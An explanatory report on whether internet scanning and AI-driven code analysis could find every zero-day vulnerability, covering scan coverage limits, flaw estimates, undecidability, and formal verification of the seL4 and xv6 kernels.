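# Whether defenders can find every zero-day vulnerability by scanning the internet

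## What zero-days are, and what scanning for them means

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. The name means that they have had zero days to fix it. Attackers prize these flaws because no update exists to stop them, so installing every available update does not protect a victim against them. Spies, criminals and companies that sell surveillance tools all use them. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. The yearly count has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021.

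Finding these flaws used to take skilled people weeks of work. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the model as finding and exploiting flaws with little human help. People had long hoped that defenders could scan the world's software, find every unknown flaw and fix it before anyone attacks. That hope has since become a serious proposal.

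### Flaws, exploits, patches and the public catalogue

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a condition in a system that lets someone violate its security policy, the stated or implied rules about what the system must and must not allow. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of flaws, define a flaw in nearly the same way, as something that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Programming mistakes are only one cause. *Vulnerability*, a definition from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, also lists configuration, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. For example, an encryption method can become a vulnerability when computers grow fast enough to break it, even if its code hasn't changed.

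Whether a program's behavior is a vulnerability can depend on its operator's policy, so examining the program alone may not be enough to find flaws. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, gives the example of a DNS server, a program that translates website names into numerical addresses. Answering a stranger's query is the server's job if the operator runs it as a public service, but a vulnerability if the operator meant it for one office. Spring also distinguishes a flaw in a product from its instances. A mistake in a word processor is a single flaw to discover, but every computer with that version installed contains an instance that somebody has to repair.

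An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability that is public but still unpatched on some machines is called an n-day, and it can stay valuable to attackers for a long time. *Darknet and Deepnet Mining for Proactive Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence* (2016) describes an exploit for an Android component that kept its high price on a criminal marketplace after newer Android versions had fixed the vulnerability, because many phone owners had not upgraded.

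Writers define "zero-day" differently. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, so their count of 90 includes only flaws whose exploitation was detected. A wider definition that includes unexploited flaws is more useful for a question about searching, since defenders want to find a flaw before its first use.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is the catalogue number of a disclosed flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that the catalogue held 418,263 records on 3 November 2026, and that there was evidence of exploitation for fewer than one in a hundred of them. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign the numbers, and only to flaws that are public or soon will be. Each record has to name at least one product that is or may be affected. Flaws in software that was never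 publicly available normally get no number, so even a serious flaw in a bank's in-house payment program will probably never appear in the catalogue.

### The life of one flaw

Imagine a file-sharing server called Larkfile, which 20,000 organisations run. In March 2023 a programmer adds a feature for downloading whole folders. The new code checks that the user has logged in, but not that they have permission to open the folder. Nothing crashes, every test passes, and version 4.0 ships in June with a zero-day that no one knows about.

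In February 2026 an outside researcher reads the code and notices the missing check. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides what follows discovery into reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The researcher reports the flaw to Larkfile's maker and promises to keep the details private for a fixed period, which Mosk notes is often 90 days. An engineer reproduces the problem and ranks it against other reports, and the company reserves a CVE identifier. Strictly speaking, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, because the people who can fix it know about it, but all 20,000 servers are still vulnerable. In April the company releases version 4.7 and publishes an advisory and the CVE record, which lists versions 4.0 to 4.6 as affected.

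Publication helps both sides. Administrators learn that they should update, and attackers can compare the old version with the new one. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) points out that this comparison narrows their search to a handful of lines. Larkfile's flaw is now an n-day. Many customers install the patch within weeks; researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks put the industry average at 55 days. The last vulnerable server, in a warehouse whose administrator has left, runs version 4.3 until somebody unplugs it in 2029, six years after the programmer wrote the flaw and three years after the patch.

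A thief could have found the missing check in 2025 and copied folders for months before anyone noticed. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş looked for real cases of this kind in records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, the attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days, and their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. The sample is small, and it can include only attacks that eventually came to light.

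Real flaws rarely have a public timeline as complete as Larkfile's. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 catalogued flaws with evidence of exploitation. None had a public date for when the flaw was reported to the vendor, and only 15.7% had any dated evidence of a patch. The records also don't include the date the faulty code was written. Claims about how long flaws stay hidden are therefore based on incomplete data.

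### Three activities that go by the name of scanning

"Scanning the internet" can mean contacting machines, searching software or watching for attacks.

A network scan sends messages to many internet addresses and records which machines reply, which services they offer and often which product and version they run. It does not find flaws. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, states that scanners of this type "do not identify vulnerabilities".

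An ordinary vulnerability scanner adds a lookup. It takes the product and version from the inventory, or reads them directly if it has an account on the machine, and matches them against a database of known flaws. In January 2026, a scanner checking the Larkfile server in the warehouse identifies version 4.3, finds no matching entry and reports nothing. In May, it reports a serious flaw in the same version, although only the database has changed and not the server. NIST's guidance on automating such checks accordingly covers only known defects. The database can also lag behind public knowledge. *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025) observes that many zero-days first become public without a CVE identifier.

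Some scanners do more than look up versions. They send test inputs modelled on known attacks and check the response, which can reveal an unlisted flaw of a familiar type. Mosk notes that automated scanners have for many years found injection flaws, in which a program treats a visitor's input as a command. But no automatic test can confirm a missing permission check, Mosk writes, because the tester has to understand how the software is meant to behave. A scanner that lacks the rules for which Larkfile user may open which folder would record an unauthorized download as a normal one.

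A code scan searches the program itself. It examines source or compiled code and reports suspected flaws, ideally each with an input that demonstrates the problem. One method is fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other misbehaviour. In another, a person or an AI model reads the code and reasons about it. Help Net Security reports that NOVA, an automated system from Palo Alto Networks, read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 flaws, of which only 85 matched anything in the public record. A version lookup on the same projects would have missed more than 99% of these flaws. It would still have missed them in August 2026, because the company had not yet published CVE identifiers for the findings.

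A code scan produces a report, which somebody still has to judge and act on. In October 2026 Anthropic began to offer free periodic scans by its strongest models to open-source projects that opt in. No person reviews the reports before they go out, so some may be wrong, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*.

Monitoring means checking network traffic, logs and the behaviour of running machines for attacks under way, and raising alarms. Some of it relies on honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers, and sinkholes, which are servers that receive traffic infected machines try to send to their controllers. Monitoring can expose a zero-day that no one has found in the code, but only after an attacker has used it. It can also miss attacks on some devices. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in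 2025 in routers, security appliances and similar equipment at the edge of networks, but they think this is an undercount because most such devices cannot run intrusion-detection software. Detecting an attack also doesn't fix the flaw. According to work by Jibunoh and colleagues that Mosk cites, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects a zero-day attack.

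A defender who wants to find unlisted flaws before they are first exploited therefore depends mainly on code scans. Once a flaw is public, network scans can show where vulnerable versions are still running.

### The proposal and what it requires

The strongest version of the proposal is that AI makes code scans so cheap and so good that defenders can search all software thoroughly, including new code before its release, and repair what they find. This has little to do with probing addresses. A 2026 essay, *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues for the proposal based on how much of the code each side has searched. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not. So far both sides have examined small parts of a very large body of code, and two small, independent searches seldom find the same flaw.

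Suppose there are 1,000 serious flaws and attackers find 2% of them, or 20. If defenders independently find 2%, they will remove an average of 0.4 of the attackers' 20. If defenders find 95%, they will remove an average of 19. At 100%, the attackers have none left, and code that defenders scan before release would give them few new ones. This calculation assumes that attackers don't deliberately search where defenders haven't, but the essay reports that attackers who use fuzzing do this by concentrating on code that nobody else fuzzes.

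Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the most confident: "The defects are finite", declares Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The security writer Bruce Schneier is more careful. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagines a "self-healing network" in which AI agents continuously scan all software and patch it on discovery, but he calls vulnerability-free code an impossible goal and would settle for code without easily findable flaws. That more modest aim could still prevent a great many attacks. The claim about *every* flaw is much more demanding, and it needs five things to hold at once:

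1. Defenders must reach all the software that attackers can reach. That includes commercial products whose source code is secret, the programs inside cameras and factory equipment, and software that a company wrote only for itself. Schneier expects AI to manage without source code before long, but lists this among the unknowns.

2. They must recognise every flaw in what they reach, including flaws like Larkfile's that crash nothing and break only an unwritten rule. Spring argues that there are always more to find.

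3. They must finish faster than new flaws appear. Programmers change software constantly, and Mozilla concedes that code written with AI may outgrow human comprehension, in which case bugs could become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

4. They must find each flaw before attackers do. The researcher's discovery in February 2026 spares Larkfile's customers entirely if nobody else has looked. If the thief has been copying folders since 2025, it only ends the theft.

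5. They must get the fixes installed, on the forgotten server in the warehouse as well as on the well-run ones. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, but warns that many systems cannot take a patch and that many others never get one.

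## What an internet-wide scan sees and misses

Defenders can find flaws only in software they can reach, and no method reaches more machines than a network scan. The scanning company Censys probes an average public address about once every two and a half minutes. But a probe reaches only the outermost layer of a machine, and most of the software lies behind it. Defenders need another way to search that software for unknown flaws.

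### From an address to a product name

Every machine on the public internet has a numerical address. IPv4, the older of the two numbering systems in use, allows 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Each address has 65,536 numbered ports, so one machine can run a website, a mail server and other services, each on its own port. A network scan starts from a list of address-and-port pairs.

ZMap, a free scanner that researchers released in 2013, works through such a list in scrambled order, which spreads the probes over many networks. It computes the order instead of storing it. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program picks a suitable number g and repeatedly multiplies by it, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the prime 2³² + 15. The sequence includes every whole number from 1 to 2³² + 14 once before it repeats, and nearly all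 of those numbers stand for an address. With the prime 7 and g = 3, for example, the sequence is 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1.

For each pair of address and port, the scanner sends a short request to open a connection. A positive answer suggests that a service is running there but doesn't prove it, because equipment along the route sometimes answers for services that don't exist. A second program therefore completes the connection and tries to exchange messages in the service's own protocol. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe their company's scanner, which waits for the server to send something, then tries the protocol officially assigned to the port, then other common ones. Even an error message can identify the service, since a server that answers a web request with a mail error is a mail server.

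The last step is to infer the product. Censys compares the replies with about 10,000 fingerprints, such as a model number in a page title, and can then look up known flaws in the matching product and version. Loose fingerprints can misidentify machines. In August 2024 the search engine Shodan listed 216,000 machines as running CODESYS, a system for industrial controllers, but only about 2,600 of them actually ran it. Its fingerprint matched any reply on one port that contained the words "operating" and "system".

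### How long a full scan takes

ZMap can send 1.488 million probes a second on a one-gigabit connection. Censys, which scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong, sends about 26.5 million a second. The times below are the number of probes divided by these rates.

| Task | Probes | One machine with ZMap | Censys at its full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One port on every IPv4 address | 4.3 billion | 48 minutes | under 3 minutes |
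| All ports on every IPv4 address | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6 years | 4 months |
| One port on every address in one IPv6 subnet | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 390,000 years | 22,000 years |

Censys checks about 200 popular or important ports every day, because services there change constantly. It uses a little under half its bandwidth to scan all the other ports in the background, which takes nine months. Many of the services found at the start of that scan will have moved or closed by the end.

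A scanner with a narrower purpose can save most of this effort. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a search for medical systems on 31 ports, which the researchers chose from protocol standards, the official port registry and the results of earlier scans. One machine could probe 31 ports across IPv4 in about a day, but the search would miss a hospital server on any other port.

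Scanners can also save probes by predicting where services are. *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports* (2023) presents GPS, a system that probes the likeliest locations first. With 3 × 10¹¹ probes, it found 98.2% of the services on about 2,000 ports. At ZMap's rate, one machine could send that many probes in a little over two days, while trying all 2,000 ports on every address would take 67 days. The saving is smaller for unusual services. When rare ports counted as much as popular ones, GPS used half as much bandwidth to find 67% of services as probing the best ports in order.

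Scanners cannot probe every address in IPv6, the newer numbering system, because it has 2¹²⁸ of them, and an internet provider typically gives a single home at least one subnet of 2⁶⁴. Researchers therefore collect addresses they have seen in use. *IPv6 Hitlist Service* (Gasser, Sattler and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of running the best-known list of such addresses. The service had gathered 5.24 billion addresses by May 2026, of which 458 million remained worth probing after it removed duplicates and addresses that had stopped answering.

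Gasser and colleagues checked how much the list leaves out by comparing it with three months of traffic through a large European provider. The list had at least one address in 87.1% of the independently run networks that sent IPv6 traffic, and in 56.5% of the smaller address blocks. When only addresses that answered a probe are counted, the share of blocks falls to 8.8%. Even these figures overstate the list's coverage, since a block of 2⁸⁰ addresses counts as found if the list has one of them. But most of the blocks appeared in the traffic for only a day or two, perhaps because providers keep moving customers to new addresses, so the list may miss fewer machines than the number of missing blocks suggests.

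### Public services that scans still miss

Censys estimates that it lists 98% of IPv4 services on the ten busiest ports but only 62% of those on all ports. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues obtained these figures by scanning a random 0.1% of all address-port pairs and checking how many of the services they found Censys already listed. Censys listed about 730 million live services, so if that was 62% of the total, roughly 450 million others were missing.

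Defenders who scan only the standard ports miss many services, and the ones they miss are probably less secure than the ones they find. *LZR* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2021) found that only 3% of services using HTTP, the basic web protocol, run on port 80, the port officially assigned to it, and that services on unexpected ports are more likely to be insecure.

A scan's results also depend on where the scanner is. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues ran the same scans from seven networks around the world and found that a scan from a single location missed, on average, between 1.6% and 8.4% of HTTP servers and between 8.3% and 18.2% of servers offering SSH, a protocol for remote login. Scans miss servers because some probes get lost during brief outages and some networks block scanners. Scanning from two or three distant places finds much of what a single location misses. Scanning faster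 can miss more servers, because more networks then block the scanner.

Most websites respond properly only to requests that include their name, because many sites can share one IP address. Censys collects names from public records of website certificates, from redirects and from records of past name lookups. It misses any site whose name appears in none of these sources. For each site it knows, Censys fetches the front page and sometimes a few other pages chosen for the application it has identified.

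### Software that never answers a probe

A home router usually has one public IPv4 address for the whole household. It passes an incoming connection to a device inside only if the owner has set up a rule allowing it. This arrangement, network address translation, hides printers, cameras and televisions from scanners and from criminals' automated attacks.

IPv6 gives most home devices their own public addresses. In *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025) tried ten predictable addresses in each likely home-sized block and received answers from 14.9 million addresses inside residential networks. They reached 11 times as many HP printers as Shodan lists in all of IPv4. Devices with randomly chosen addresses mostly stayed out of reach, because no known method guesses such addresses faster than trial and error. The change to IPv6 therefore exposes some previously hidden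 devices to both defenders and attackers, but makes a complete count impossible.

An internet-wide scan misses the far larger number of systems that companies keep behind firewalls, including payroll systems, databases and the controllers that run production lines. In August 2024, Censys found about 42,000 machines that responded over Modbus, a common protocol for industrial controllers. That count excludes controllers on isolated factory networks, although an attacker might still reach one through an infected laptop or a stolen password.

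Phones and desktop programs are also hard to examine from outside, because they mostly start connections and seldom accept them. A flaw in a document reader is triggered when someone opens a file, which a probe never does. Rye and colleagues got responses from some iPhones through a service that the phones use to synchronise data, but finding that port open doesn't show whether the phone's browser or messaging programs have flaws.

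A scanner can reach very little of a server's code, even when the server is fully public. Larkfile's faulty code runs only after a user has logged in and asked to download a folder, so a scanner that reads the login page never triggers it. Other flaws require a longer sequence, such as placing an order, cancelling it and then requesting a refund. Sending more probes or probing more ports doesn't help a scanner reach such code.

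### Why defenders don't test strangers' machines

A scanner could go further and send each machine the strange inputs that fuzzing uses. A crash is useful when a tester does this to a copy of the program in a laboratory, but crashing someone else's server causes an outage, perhaps in a hospital or a water plant.

Even valid probes can do harm. Censys once sent a probe that complied with its protocol but triggered a bug in some Juniper routers. Censys stopped scanning, tested a patch with Juniper, and resumed slowly after Juniper had had time to update the devices. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues describe this as their one notable incident that affected a large number of devices. The probe was meant only to identify a service, whereas a worldwide search for unknown flaws would send far riskier inputs to far more kinds of machines.

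The law also limits what a scan can test. Many countries make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, for example under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. What is legal depends on the country and the facts. Reading a page that a server shows to every visitor is usually legal, but guessing a password or using a flaw to confirm that it exists may not be, even if the tester means well.

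Censys never tries to exploit a flaw, get past a login or reach devices behind network address translation. Attackers run riskier tests on anyone's machines, and owners may do the same on their own. Building a safe check for an internet-wide scan takes a lot of manual work even when the flaw is already public, and Durumeric, Clark and colleagues report that it is sometimes impossible.

### What government scanners test

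Several governments scan their own country's machines. They mostly look for flaws that are already known.

Scanning by the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covers any internet-accessible system hosted in the UK. In its published example, a probe requests a login page that contains a version number, which staff can match to a disclosed flaw. A senior specialist checks every probe before use, and owners can opt out. A separate British service monitors 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of weakness. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (February 2026) reports that the service has cut the median time to fix faulty domain-name records from 50 days to 8. This improves security by finding familiar mistakes sooner. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) describes another new service, run by Netcraft for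 the NCSC, that also warns owners who never signed up for alerts.

In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA scans organisations that enrol. According to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services*, the basic service covers only static public IPv4 addresses. CISA's *Vulnerability Scanning* (2022) describes its tests as "non-intrusive checks" for known vulnerabilities and weak configurations. Enrolled organisations can also have CISA check their public web applications for common types of flaw. This check could find a flaw that no catalogue lists, especially in a program the organisation wrote itself, but it requires the owner's agreement, so it can't extend to the whole internet.

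Among scans done without asking each owner, Japan's NOTICE project goes furthest, because it tries to log in to the devices it finds. The state research institute NICT tries several hundred simple or factory-set username and password combinations on Japanese devices that accept logins from the internet. When one works, NICT informs the internet provider, which warns the customer. Japan had to change the law to allow this, and the change came into force in November 2018.

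In *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*, a talk on why security lags behind the spread of connected devices, Takashima (2026) reports that NOTICE has since expanded to look for vulnerable firmware, the software built into devices. The talk also describes how NICT helped to find a new flaw in a Japanese mobile router. After the institute's attack sensors recorded suspicious traffic, NICT and the manufacturer studied a real device, found the flaw and registered a CVE identifier. NOTICE then began to warn owners. The scan helped to locate affected routers only after monitoring and laboratory work had uncovered the flaw. Internet providers have asked whether NICT could also survey devices from inside homes, and the institute is planning a service that would.

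### Flaws that do show from outside

The best-known exception concerns cryptographic keys. Many servers prove their identity with RSA. Each server publishes a very large number, its public key, and keeps secret the two prime numbers whose product is that number. Nobody can feasibly work out the primes from one well-made key. But if two keys share a prime, a quick calculation of their greatest common divisor finds it. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, which gives 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13.

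*Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger et al., 2012) collected public keys from servers across the IPv4 internet and compared them. It computed the private keys of about one in 200 of the servers that used TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. Many of these were routers and other small devices that had created their keys soon after they were first switched on, before they had gathered enough unpredictable data. As a result, different devices had generated the same prime.

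This flaw was visible from outside because a server sends its public key to everyone who connects. The researchers didn't need to log in, send unusual inputs or run any hidden code. But they needed keys from very many machines, since a weak key looks normal until someone compares it with another that shares its prime. Few flaws can be detected from what a server sends in an ordinary connection, and Larkfile's missing check can't. Scans have revealed other weaknesses, though. Of the 307 research papers based on ZMap data that Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues identified, 38 used the scanner to find weaknesses in TLS and the cryptography beneath it.

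Scans can also reveal dangerous configurations. In October 2024 Censys found that anyone could operate the control panels for the water systems of 268 US towns and cities without logging in. The federal Environmental Protection Agency, with help from state officials, worked with the utilities to take more than 97% of the panels off the internet. A version lookup would not have revealed these serious flaws, but each belonged to one installation. In Spring's distinction between a flaw in a product and its instances, network scans mainly help to find the instances.

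### The code that defenders would have to search

A code scan needs a copy of the program itself. Nobody has a complete list of the world's software, but most of it falls into four groups, based on who can get a copy.

Open-source software is the easiest to obtain because anyone can download the source code. *Curves of Error* (Geer, 2019), a column for the computing association USENIX, reported that the six largest collections of open-source packages held 1.75 million packages in 2019 and were adding about 1,000 a day. Palo Alto Networks' scan of 3,915 projects would have covered about one in 450 of even the 2019 total, counting each project as one package.

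Makers of proprietary software keep the source code private. Outsiders who can buy or download the compiled program can still examine it, though this takes more work than reading source code. They can't do this with an online service, because the program stays on the provider's computers. Only the provider, or a tester it has given access, can search such a service thoroughly.

Firmware sits inside cars, cameras, routers and other machines. A researcher may have to buy the device and extract the firmware from its memory chips, and there are thousands of models. Old firmware also stays in use for a long time. Takashima found that devices launched since new Japanese security rules took effect in 2020 made up less than 10% of those that NOTICE could log into. Firmware can also be very large, and Geer cites 150 million lines of code for a 2016 Ford pickup truck.

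The fourth group is software that an organisation wrote for its own use. Outsiders have no copy and often don't know that it exists. Only the owner can scan it or permit someone else to, so a worldwide search would need the cooperation of every organisation that has such software.

How much new code arrives each year is uncertain. Geer made a rough calculation in 2019 that still gives a sense of the scale. It starts from 100 billion new lines of code a year and an old rule of thumb of 40 errors per thousand lines:

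100,000,000,000 × 0.04 = 4 billion new errors a year

The errors Geer calls "flaws" include bugs of every kind, most of which don't affect security. If 1% of them are vulnerabilities, there would be 40 million new ones each year. Geer then supposes that attackers turn one in 200 of these into a working exploit, or 200,000 a year, and that half of those exploits eventually become public.

All of these inputs are uncertain. The 100 billion lines come from a magazine's claim that Geer calls unsubstantiated. As a check, the column multiplies 20 million developers by 10,000 to 15,000 lines each. The product is 200 to 300 billion lines, two to three times the claim, but the column mistakenly puts it at 20–30% of the claim. The share of errors that matter for security is also uncertain. Geer also cites the security company Veracode's rate of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, which would give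 10 million a year instead of 40 million. With the lowest and highest of these inputs, the estimate ranges from 10 million to 120 million new vulnerabilities a year.

Those totals probably overstate what an attacker could use, because programmers throw away much of what they write, fix many errors before release and produce a lot of code that no outsider will reach. Yet even the lowest total is about 24 times the number of records in the entire CVE catalogue as of November 2026. Either the estimate is much too high or the catalogue contains a small fraction of the flaws that exist, and quite possibly both.

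AI now writes much new code, and Geer's inputs predate that change. If AI tools led to five times as many lines a year, the number of vulnerabilities per line would have to fall by 80% to keep the yearly total of vulnerabilities the same. That is conceivable, since AI models can also review code before it is released. But for proprietary, built-in and in-house software, usually only the owner can do that review.

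## Why no general procedure can list every flaw in a program

Even with a copy of every program in the world, defenders would still have to recognise every flaw in each one. A mathematical result from 1936 limits how well any procedure can do this. The result does not show that flaws are endless, and researchers have proved that some programs contain no flaws of certain kinds.

### The halting problem

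The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later or might never stop.

For example, a short program can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop if it finds any. The program never stops, because no such numbers exist. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

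Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it loops. H's prediction about D is therefore wrong when D runs on its own text, so H can't exist.

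In 1951 Henry Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs show a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it shows that behaviour. A tool can check whether a program contains a certain word, because that depends only on the program's text. But no tool can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever send its password file to a stranger, because that depends on the program's behaviour.

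This rules out a perfect flaw detector. For any program P, one can build a program Q that first runs P in a sealed-off part of memory, where P can do no harm. If P halts, Q sends the password file to anyone who asks, which the security policy forbids. Q therefore has a flaw exactly when P halts, so a detector that was right about every program could solve the halting problem by checking Q. If P is the Fermat search, Q is secure, but showing this requires a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

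AI models are programs too, so the limit applies to them however capable they become. Any detector must sometimes miss a flaw, raise a false alarm or give no answer.

In principle, a computer can still list a single program's flaws if it can recognise a violation when one occurs. It runs the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. This eventually finds every input that causes a violation. But there is no general way to know when the list is complete, so a defender whose list is still empty can't tell whether the program is secure or its first flaw has yet to appear.

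### Spring's case for unlimited flaws

Spring uses these results to argue that the supply of undiscovered flaws is effectively unlimited. Defenders should therefore concentrate on installing patches quickly and on building systems that keep working when one part fails.

The argument begins with Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. Spring imagines a function that labels every state of a program as secure or vulnerable, where a state is roughly the full contents of the program's memory at one moment. The function would have to compute how many states the program passes through, which would reveal whether the program halts. No function can determine that for all programs.

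Real computers have limited memory, so an isolated one must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. Its halting problem is therefore solvable in principle. Spring replies that a network connection or a person at a keyboard lets a program read and write an effectively unlimited amount of data. Spring also argues that even an isolated computer has too many states to check.

The example is a program that can use 3.5 GB of memory on a mid-range phone from 2020. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of states is

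256^3,500,000,000 ≈ 10^8,428,839,878

Spring supposes that verification, which means proving properties of a program mathematically, can reduce each kilobyte of memory to a single statement, leaving about 3.4 million statements. Spring puts the possible interactions between them at 10^1,028,912, roughly the number of ways 3.4 million statements can each be true or false. Cryptographers consider the roughly 10^77 possible 256-bit encryption keys far too many to search. Since the number of interactions is vastly larger even after this reduction, Spring concludes that we must assume undiscovered flaws remain.

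### Where the argument goes too far

Undecidability rules out any single method that works for all programs. It does not show that every program has endless flaws, or even one. A program that prints the date and stops has no flaw if its policy allows that. Programmers can avoid writing code like Q, whose security depends on a hard mathematical problem.

A single flaw can also produce many vulnerable states. If a program fails to check the length of a name, any name that is too long may corrupt its memory. The number of such names is unlimited, but they all depend on the same mistake, and one repair fixes it. Spring accepts that many states can belong to one flaw, but never shows that the number of separate flaws in a real program is unlimited.

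The paper also mistakenly treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". A set is countable if its members fit into a numbered list, even an endless one. Spring suggests that a countable set of flaws might be acceptable because a program could then list them all, but that doesn't follow. The programs that never halt form a countable set, since every program is a finite text, yet no procedure can list exactly those programs.

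A proof can cover many states at once, so a large number of states does not prevent one either. For example, a program might take a whole number of up to 512 bits, divide it by ten and use the remainder to choose from a table with entries 0 to 9. There are about 10^154 possible inputs, far more than anyone could test. But division by ten always leaves a remainder between 0 and 9, so the program never reads outside the table.

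Spring gives a similar example: one statement of a few dozen characters covers all 2^8192 possible states of a one-kilobyte array. But the calculation then relies on the assumption that someone must check the combinations of such statements one by one. Further proofs can cover the combinations together, just as one statement covers all the array's states.

Large systems are hard for automatic tools to check because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components, as Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Tools cope by handling whole sets of states together or by ignoring details, but ignoring details can produce false alarms. People who write proofs with a computer's help can handle even infinitely many states, but Heiser (2021) notes in *Verification and seL4* that this takes a lot of labour.

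### The seL4 kernel

The best-known such proof is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a flaw there can expose everything else on the machine. Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) reported the proof when seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's instructions.

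The researchers wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the C code always does it. The code therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Later proofs cover integrity (programs can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (programs can't read data without permission). For some processors, a proof also links the C code to the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

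Donaldson puts the whole seL4 development at about 200,000 lines of proof, or more than 20 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that design, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, and that a repeat would take fewer than 10. The group found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of them through testing and student projects before the main work of verifying that code began.

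The proof also depends on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as described in the mathematical model. About 340 lines of assembly (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, although nobody has proved that they are. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing channels, which can leak secrets through how long an operation takes.

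seL4's *What the Proof Implies* answers the question of whether the kernel has zero bugs with "Yes, of course, and no, of course not". The proved code has no bugs as measured against its specification, but users may expect things that the specification leaves out. That is still enough to refute the claim that any useful program must contain undiscovered mistakes in its code.

### How AI changed the cost of proof

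Until recently, few organisations could afford this kind of work. AI models suit it well because a proof checker, an ordinary program that verifies each step, rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Donaldson, who had largely left the field for software testing because proofs didn't scale to large programs, describes a sudden improvement in late 2025 in what models could prove.

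Even small models can help with verification. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It proved 51.67% of 660 important theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of seL4 theorems.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a larger project, in which the researchers used AI agents to verify the whole of xv6, an operating-system kernel built for teaching and not designed with proof in mind. The researchers planned the proof and helped design its specifications, while the agents did most of the writing. The researchers gave the agents 6,058 instructions, typically about 13 words long. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting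 rented computers or the researchers' time.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof development | about 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, about a fifth of them generated by ordinary tools |
| Effort on the proof | about 20 person-years | 102 days for two researchers with AI agents |
| Bugs found in the system | 160 | 11 |
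| Updating the proof | about a person-year after one new feature | typically 35 minutes of agent time after a change |

The comparison is rough because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods, and its labor-intensive update was for a substantial new feature, while most of the xv6 updates were routine. The xv6 proof also does not show that programs can't leak data to one another. Even so, the xv6 work took two people 102 days full time, or about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

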